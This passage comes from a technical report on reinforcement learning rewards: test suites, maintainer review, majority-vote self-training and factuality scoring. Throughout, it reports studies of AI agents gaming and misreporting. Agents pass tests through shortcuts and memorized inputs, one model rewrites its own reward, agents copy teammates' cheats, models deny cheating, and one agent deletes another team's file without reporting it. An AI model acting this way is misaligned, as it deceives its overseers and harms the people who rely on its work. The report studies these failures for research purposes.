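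RLVR also depends on ground truth that someone produced before training. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes the two usual forms, a reference answer for a mathematics problem and a set of test cases for a coding problem. Some methods need no known answer and instead reward agreement among a model's own answers. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets full reward, because reliably checking the steps remains an open problem. Similarly, a program that crashes on an empty list will pass any test suite that doesn't include one.

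### Tests from real software projects

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the original fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs the tests that failed before the original fix, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass.

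The tests come from the developers who originally fixed the problems. OpenAI warns that such tests may reject correct solutions, because a developer writes them to check one specific change. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks have flaws.

A pass or fail result also can't rank two patches that both pass. In the usual DPO recipe, they would tie and the developer would drop the pair, even if a maintainer would accept one and reject the other.

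### Patches that passed the tests but needed more work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a human review of the same code. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run commands and edit files but could not see the tests. It passed all the tests for a task in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

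METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks to decide whether the project could merge it (add it to the main code) without substantial extra work. They judged none of the 15 ready, including the four that had passed the tests. The counts below are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
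| Too few new tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

The tests separated code that worked from code that didn't, but the other problems were about as common in both groups. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji made of several symbols. The agent's function worked as well as the human one, but it lacked proper tests or documentation and repeated work that an existing function in the project did.

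METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing attempts, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task. These are rough estimates by METR's staff, who don't maintain the projects. Both projects also have very high standards, so other teams might have accepted some of the code.

Four attempts are too few to estimate how often a passing patch is acceptable. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, about 6% of samples of four would include no patch that was ready.

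### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

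METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Part of the reason is that reviewers differ in what they accept. Developers can also normally revise a patch after the first review, but they couldn't do so here.

METR therefore gives the gap between tests and maintainers in two forms. The pass rate p was 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate a. When METR divided a by 0.68, so that human patches would count as 100%, the gap was 24.2 points:

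p − a = 34.9

p − a/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a/0.68 − a = 10.7, so a is about 23% and p about 58%.

| | Out of 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58 |
| Accepted by a maintainer | 23 |
| Accepted, after correction for the 68% | 33 |

Maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, so the pass rate overstates acceptable work by a factor of about 2.5. After the correction, the share accepted is 58% and the factor is about 1.7.

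The correction assumes that maintainers were as strict with the models' patches as with the human ones. If they recognized some of the human patches from their own projects, 68% is too high and the true factor is below 1.7. But METR also told them to ignore missing tests, and 14 of the 15 attempts in the 2025 study had lacked tests. Requiring tests would have widened the gap.

The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so no single factor suits every project. Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not solving the problem. The opposite error, in which an acceptable patch fails the tests, seems rarer. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found acceptable ones for only 1 of 27 tasks.

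The gap looks even larger when expressed as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR cautions that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones, because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

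Better instructions or a chance to respond to feedback might fix many of the rejected patches, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than the pass rate, but this evidence largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

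### How training rewards a false pass

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task the reward is supposed to measure. It is a common cause of over-optimization. *TritonRL* (2025) describes an example in which models were trained to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Some models passed the tests by calling ready-made functions from a software library instead of writing the kernel themselves.

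Even a rare false pass can have a large effect on training. Suppose a model really solves a share s of its attempts, and the tests wrongly pass a share f of the rest. The share of rewards that the model doesn't deserve is:

f(1 − s) / ( s + f(1 − s) )

If 1% of incorrect programs pass the tests (f = 1%), a model that succeeds in half of its attempts gets about 1% of its rewards for incorrect programs. That share rises to about half for a model that succeeds in only 1% of its attempts. A test suite that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be useless for hard ones.

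GRPO makes this worse because it gives rare successes a large weight. If four of eight attempts pass, each of the four gets a weight of +1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65, whether it solved the problem or cheated. This may help explain why Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when their checker had made very few errors at the start of training.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

An agent can also exploit tests while it works, without any training on them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied this with 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Each task had a visible test suite, which the agent could run, and a hidden one. The visible suite averaged 59 tests and checked features one at a time, while the hidden suite averaged 93 tests and used the same features in combination. For a database, visible tests might check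 joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. The written specification required both.

The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly all agents passed almost every visible test, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points, depending on the strategy for choosing which version of the code to improve next. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

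Large gaps grew with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents work longer did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it could be ordinary failure. An agent that builds each feature correctly but can't make them work together isn't necessarily cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. Other cases were plainly cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorized test inputs. A developer who sees only the visible results can't tell any of these programs from one that works.

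### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Reward hacking is a bigger problem if it spreads beyond the task where it started. In an early study, Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that each offered a chance to cheat, starting with mild forms and moving to worse ones, to see whether the models would go on to tamper with the reward itself. In one example, a model changed its own reward to always return a perfect score of 100 and didn't tell the user. This example shows that tampering is possible, but not how likely it is.

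In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how cheating spreads among agents that work together. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, empty record, passing the visible tests is enough | 33% |
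| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing only an empty record earlier | 32% |

The last two rows matter most for safety. The agents had a new problem and no cheat to copy, but those that had seen one before were more than twice as likely to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents had only seen a cheat and had not been rewarded for it in training, so the experiments isolate the effect of exposure.

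Developers can't rely on a model's own account of how it passed a test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### Cheating rates of current models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

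| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best model cheated in about one in 125 runs and the worst in well over half. The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences near the top of the table could easily be chance, but the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large for that. Newer models from Anthropic and Google also cheated less than some of their older ones, which suggests that developers can reduce the rate, although the tracker doesn't show how.

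These rates describe behaviour in Gray Swan's scenarios, which cover much more than software tests, so they do not estimate how many passing patches are fraudulent. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating rates are much higher in other tests, partly because the tasks differ and partly because some researchers look more closely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so the pass rate overstated real success by a factor of about 1.6. An earlier audit of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs.

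The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the reason for measuring cheating on everyday work. A model that cheats when little depends on the result may also cheat when the stakes are much higher.

### Better tests and added review

These faults might be specific to particular test suites, and better tests might fix them. *SpecBench* partly supports this. Its hidden tests exposed broken programs that had passed the visible tests, without adding any requirement to the specification. But Zhao and colleagues used the hidden tests only for evaluation. They did not study whether making the combined tests part of the reward would lead agents to write better software or to find new ways around the tests.

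Hiding the tests prevents only some shortcuts. In METR's 2025 study, the agent never saw the tests and so could not write code to fit them, but in several runs it found the human developer's finished solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. Stricter tests are more likely to reject correct solutions that work differently from the original. Even a perfect test of what a program does would miss unclear documentation and code that is hard to maintain, which accounted for many of the problems METR found. METR suggests that judge models might score these qualities, but leaves open how well their scores could replace test results.

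Telling models not to cheat can sharply reduce cheating, but it doesn't eliminate it. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before.

Human review catches faults that tests can't, but maintainers are slow, and their verdicts on the human patches show that they are also inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents already produce more code than any developer can review, which is why so much depends on the tests.

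AI reviewers are faster, but Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection once other agents have seen it. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Developers who run teams of agents should therefore probably remove rejected work from the shared record as well as refuse to merge it.

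Running the tests first and reviewing only what passes is a sensible way to check finished work. At the rates in METR's 2026 study, maintainers would read 58 of every 100 patches, accept 23, and miss few good ones. This arrangement is impractical for training because it requires far too much human review. If a training run scored 100,000 patches, people would still have to read about 58,000 of them.

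## Answers scored by agreement when the correct answer is unknown

Software tests and answer keys exist only because someone wrote them. For a new mathematics problem there may be no answer to compare with, and as models improve, fewer people can supply one. One substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct:

1. Sample several answers to one question, for example 64.
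2. Extract the final result from each answer and count how often each result occurs.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer with the most common result and 0 to the others.
4. Train on these rewards, usually with GRPO, and repeat with the updated model.

A developer can compute an agreement score at any time because it needs no reference answer or second model. But the score measures consistency, so a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer can still score well.

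### When a majority vote teaches the truth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sampled answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. With eleven samples, the majority is right if at least six are:

P(majority right) = Σₖ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eleven samples are right.

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority right, 11 samples | Majority right, 101 samples |
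|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 92% | over 99.9% |

All eleven rewards are correct if the majority answer is right and reversed if it is wrong. Training therefore tends to reinforce the correct answer only where the model already favours it. At p = 0.6, about three in four updates make the correct answer more probable, which makes the next vote more reliable. At p = 0.4, about three in four make a wrong answer more probable, and the next vote is less reliable.

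More samples make both effects stronger. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the chance U that a vote picks the wrong answer into two parts:

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the majority answer among the samples differs from the most probable one. In the example, V is 0.25 with eleven samples, so U is 0.25 at p = 0.6 and 0.75 at p = 0.4. Drawing more samples reduces V but does not change B. A developer generally cannot find B from the model's answers, because 90% agreement looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

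Voting can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.6 on 70% of questions and 0.4 on the other 30%, where its most common answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%, even though none of those answers has changed and the model is now wrong every time on the other 30% of questions.

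### Gains from training on unanswered test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a benchmark's questions without using the answers, then tested the model on the same questions. The paper calls this test-time reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AMC is a mathematics competition like AIME, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

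| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of the starting model's majority vote. If training had only amplified the majority answers, accuracy would have stopped at the majority vote's level, as in the 70% example, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

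The method also improved AIME scores, although the vote initially picked the correct answer on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten samples contain three 7s and seven other wrong numbers, all different. The vote picks 7 and wrongly rewards three samples, but the other seven correctly get 0. Across the AIME problems, 92% of individual rewards were correct.

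That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model got about 13% of AIME answers right before training, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. GRPO also weights the rewards unevenly. In the example, each 7 gets a weight of +1.53 and every other answer gets −0.65, so training reinforces only 7, which is wrong.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the small Qwen model solved 25.9% of problems at the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, barely more than the 22.3% it solved at the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. The untrained model probably failed many easy problems because it rambled, and almost any training that taught it to finish its answers would have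 helped.

### Random rewards as a control

Rewards that contain no information about correctness can also raise scores. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained on random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

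Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposed cause is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. Another proposed cause is clipping, a limit on how far one update can move a probability, which may amplify habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompts matter. When an OLMo 2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the outcome depended on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve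 a mathematics problem.

Comparing a model before and after training can't show that the metric caused any improvement. Each study needs a second run with the same model, prompts and settings but random rewards, and only improvement beyond that run can be credited to the metric. For training on preference pairs, the equivalent is to randomly choose which output in each pair is labeled as preferred. Testing another model family and a benchmark newer than the model guards against memorized answers.

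Zuo and colleagues found that training on answers chosen by vote worked nearly as well as training on the true answers, but they tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where random rewards achieve about three quarters of the same gain. Their 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence that voting helps, because random rewards have done little for Llama models.

### Early gains and later collapse

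In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the voting method for longer, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on other competition problems. Its peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy whichever collection it was trained on, and with two of the collections it did as well as a model trained on the true answers.

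On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. A model that always answers "1" gets the maximum reward because its answers always agree. Training on the true answers kept improving the model past that point.

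Without a run that used random rewards, it is hard to say how much of the early gain came from voting. This doesn't weaken the evidence of collapse, because that evidence came from a direct comparison with true answers.

Collapse also removes the disagreement among a model's answers that developers often take as a sign that it is unsure. After training on agreement, the model can give the same wrong answer every time, which will falsely reassure a user who asks again to check.

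### Rewards for the model's own confidence

Voting is one of several ways to turn a model's certainty into a score. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with four scores computed from token probabilities, using a small Qwen3 model and the DAPO problems. All five methods helped at first and later failed in different ways.

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer:

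r(x, y) = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other scores averaged certainty over the tokens, which removes the advantage of short answers. But repetition raises these scores, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times, and the model filled its answers with repeated text.

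Voting declined more slowly, as did self-certainty, a score that measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. Tuning the settings only delayed the decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Training on a problem where the model preferred a wrong answer could still help on other problems. Six such problems each led the model to solve two others it had previously got wrong. This fits Zuo's finding that accuracy can exceed the starting model's majority vote. It also means a developer can't judge the effect of training from the training questions alone.

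### What predicts collapse

The number of training problems strongly affects whether training collapses. With 600 training steps in every run, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but the reward and true accuracy diverged with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when nearly all the initial votes were wrong. Small sets seem to change the model's behaviour only locally, which helps explain why training on a short benchmark looks safe.

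Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation in which some parameters affect only one problem, while others push the answers to all problems in the same direction, such as toward a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameters get 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters get signal from all of them. As the number of problems grows, each answer takes longer to settle, which gives a shared preference more time to take over.

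For problems with two answers, Ding derives the number of problems above which collapse becomes likely:

N = ln(1/δ) / ( λ² ln[ F\* / F(p) ] )

δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, λ is the strength of the shared parameters, and p is the initial probability of each problem's favoured answer. With votes among three samples, F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the average push towards that answer, and F\* is its maximum, 0.096, which it reaches at p = 0.79. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the critical number about five times larger. If p starts above 0.79, the simplified model never collapses.

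Simulations matched the formula well, but a small neural network was less predictable. Ding trained it to identify which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Forecasts made before training were right only about 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

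He and colleagues measure how long a model trains before it collapses, which they define as the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they decide whether a reward is correct by comparing it with the true reward, so a developer would need known answers to apply the definition as written.

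### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so holding out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, was enough to find the peak and stop training there. Collecting all the votes from the starting model and keeping those labels fixed gave similar accuracy without the instability, since repeating one answer no longer earns a full reward. Training only on the third of problems with the strongest initial agreement also delayed collapse, but none of these methods corrects a majority that was wrong from the start.

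The same limit applies to most refinements of the vote. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when a vote is close, and their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 tests. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts only strong majorities as correct and also labels some answers as wrong. Both methods reduce the damage from unlucky samples, but neither stops an error that wins a strong majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote discards every minority answer, including correct ones on hard problems.

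To preserve those minority answers, Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for rare answers to the reward. They calculate that its weight must exceed 1/ln(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or about 0.29 for 32 samples, and two to three times that if the developer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. In their test on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32, but the average single answer got worse. They also prove that encouraging exploration equally across all answers can't change which answer is most common.

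Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased versions of a question or takes the reward from a separate model, and reports that this makes training stable. An error repeated across the rephrased versions would still go undetected. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round, and uses external tools to check answers before counting them.

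Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and had each model judge its own solutions. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200 as the model tried outputs that might pass its own check without being correct. The share then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. A chat-trained version's accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%. Few open questions in medicine or policy are this easy to check.

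### Combining correctness with consistency

Where correct answers do exist, consistency can help choose among the solutions that reach them. In *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) first sort a model's solutions into right and wrong. They then pair each wrong solution with a right one that resembles it. For every token the two have in common, they compute

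c = exp( −| log P₊ − log P₋ | )

PCPO scores each pair of right and wrong solutions using token probabilities. For each token compared, it takes the probabilities in the right and wrong solutions, P₊ and P₋, and divides the smaller by the larger, so 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.5. It then adds up these values and divides the sum by the length of the wrong solution to get the pair's score. PCPO keeps the highest-scoring pairs and gives them more weight in a variant of DPO.

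The table compares it, after two rounds of training, with IRPO, which selects pairs using only known answers, and ScPO, which selects them using only votes. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Pairs selected by | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | Mathstral 7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.3 | 30.8 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| Known answers (IRPO) | 81.1 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 79.8 |
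| Votes (ScPO) | 81.6 | 32.2 | 60.4 | 80.8 |
| Known answers and consistency (PCPO) | 82.8 | 33.2 | 61.8 | 81.4 |

PCPO leads in every column, but one point on MATH-500 is only five problems. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama on each method's pairs with ordinary DPO, PCPO's lead over voting on MATH-500 shrank from 1.0 to 0.2 points, so PCPO's loss accounts for much of the benefit. More strikingly, voting did at least as well as using known answers. That is encouraging for problems of this difficulty, but it is little evidence of how well voting would work on questions where most of the model's answers share an error.

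### Confidence compared with Wikipedia

Long answers contain many claims, so they have no single result to vote on. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an early study of 7-billion-parameter models, compared two ways of ranking such answers for DPO. The texts were short biographies and answers to medical questions, which GPT-3.5 split into separate claims.

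One score, FactScore, is the share of claims that a checking model finds supported by Wikipedia. The other is based on a language model's confidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and the language model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and the text's score was the average over all its claims.

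The next table shows the results for Llama 2, including the chat version that Meta had trained on human preferences.

| Training | Biographies, wrong claims | Biographies, correct claims per text | Medical, wrong claims | Medical, correct claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29.9% | 12.2 | 36.5% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 25.2% | 19.0 | 36.4% | 9.6 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 15.4% | 11.3 | 29.6% | 11.4 |
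| DPO, pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 10.5% | 17.1 | 21.7% | 12.5 |

Scoring answers by the model's confidence halved the error rate for biographies without using any reference text, but scoring them against Wikipedia did better on every measure. With Llama 1 on medical questions, confidence scoring reduced the error rate only from 37.0% to 35.8%, while Wikipedia scoring reduced it to 29.3%. Asking the model the same question 20 times reveals guesses, because they vary, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

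The comparison favours Wikipedia somewhat, because FactScore both ranked those pairs and evaluated the results. Human checkers confirmed that training on Wikipedia-ranked pairs helped Llama 1, reducing its error rate for biographies from 41.8% to 15.4%. They did not check the models trained on confidence-ranked pairs. The confidence scores also came from Llama 1 even when Llama 2 was being trained, so they measured an older model's certainty. Both sets of pairs went through the same training, so the difference between them is more informative than either gain alone. Training on shuffled pairs would have shown how much DPO contributed by itself.

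### High factuality scores from saying less

After confidence training, Llama 2 also made fewer correct claims. A score based on the share of true claims encourages this, since one safe sentence can score 100% while a detailed answer with 45 true claims and 5 false ones scores 90%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a second trick. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one of their models said that he was an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law. Nearly everything was true and very little of it answered the question. They propose a reward with three parts:

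R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ W

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those that VeriScore finds supported by web search results. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The three parts reward accuracy, detail and relevance, with λ and μ as weights. The team made VeriScore fast enough for training by checking claims in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

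The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT on the most accurate of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
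| SFT, then GRPO with accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

SFT clearly made the model say less, but GRPO on accuracy alone did not, perhaps because the +1 in the formula scores a single true claim at only 0.5 and ten true claims at 0.91. GRPO did make the answers less relevant, and adding the reward for detail made them even less relevant, although both factuality measures improved. The model that did best on those measures had the lowest win rate in the table.

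The relevance term fixed this problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model. Giving detail a large weight brought the problem back, so choosing how to weight the terms requires a judgement about what users want.

That judgement relies on models at every step. Llama-3.1-8B supplied the relevance reward, GPT-4o determined the win rates, and the original version of VeriScore did the final fact-checking. Using different models for training and evaluation makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one judge's quirks. People did not check the answers, because the team considered human fact-checking too expensive at an estimated $4 per answer.

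## Combining a metric with a small number of human judgements

Most developers can't afford to have people judge every output, but many can pay for a few hundred judgements. They can use this small sample to correct a metric's average score, check whether a model labels outputs about as well as a person, or train a program to label many more. The sample's value depends mostly on how closely the metric follows human judgement on individual outputs.

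### When a metric ranks systems better than people do

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two translation systems is better. Human scores are right on average, but they vary a lot from one judgement to the next, so a small sample can put the wrong system ahead. A metric can score so many outputs that its average hardly varies, but it may consistently favour one system. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared these two kinds of error. The standard way to put them on one scale is:

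mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far an estimate is off on average, and variance is how much it changes from sample to sample. With n human judgements per system and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two systems' average scores has no bias and a variance of 2σ²/n. A metric that scores a very large number of outputs has almost no variance, so its error is b², where b is the typical size of its bias when it compares two systems. The two methods are equally accurate when

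n = 2σ² / b²

If σ is 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100 and b is 1.5 points, the crossover is at 556 judgements per system. The next table shows how often each method would pick the worse system if the true difference were 2 points and the metric's bias were normally distributed across pairs of systems.

| Method | Typical error in the difference | Picks the worse system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human judgements per system | 3.5 points | 29% |
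| 400 human judgements per system | 1.8 points | 13% |
| 556 human judgements per system | 1.5 points | 9% |
| 1,600 human judgements per system | 0.9 points | 1% |
| Metric, unlimited outputs | 1.5 points | 9% |

Wei and Jia found that BERTScore was as accurate as about 600 human judgements per system when comparing 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT 2016 to 2019. Raters who gave every translation its exact average human score would still have needed about 300 judgements per system to match it, because a system's translations differ in quality and a small sample may contain too many good or bad ones.

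They also split each metric's disagreement with the human ranking into parts. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| | BERTScore, translation | BLEU, translation | ROUGE, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the human ranking | 10.2 | 14.1 | 29.6 |
| Noise in the human ranking | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Bias of the metric | 8.6 | 12.7 | 29.4 |
| Variance of the metric | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

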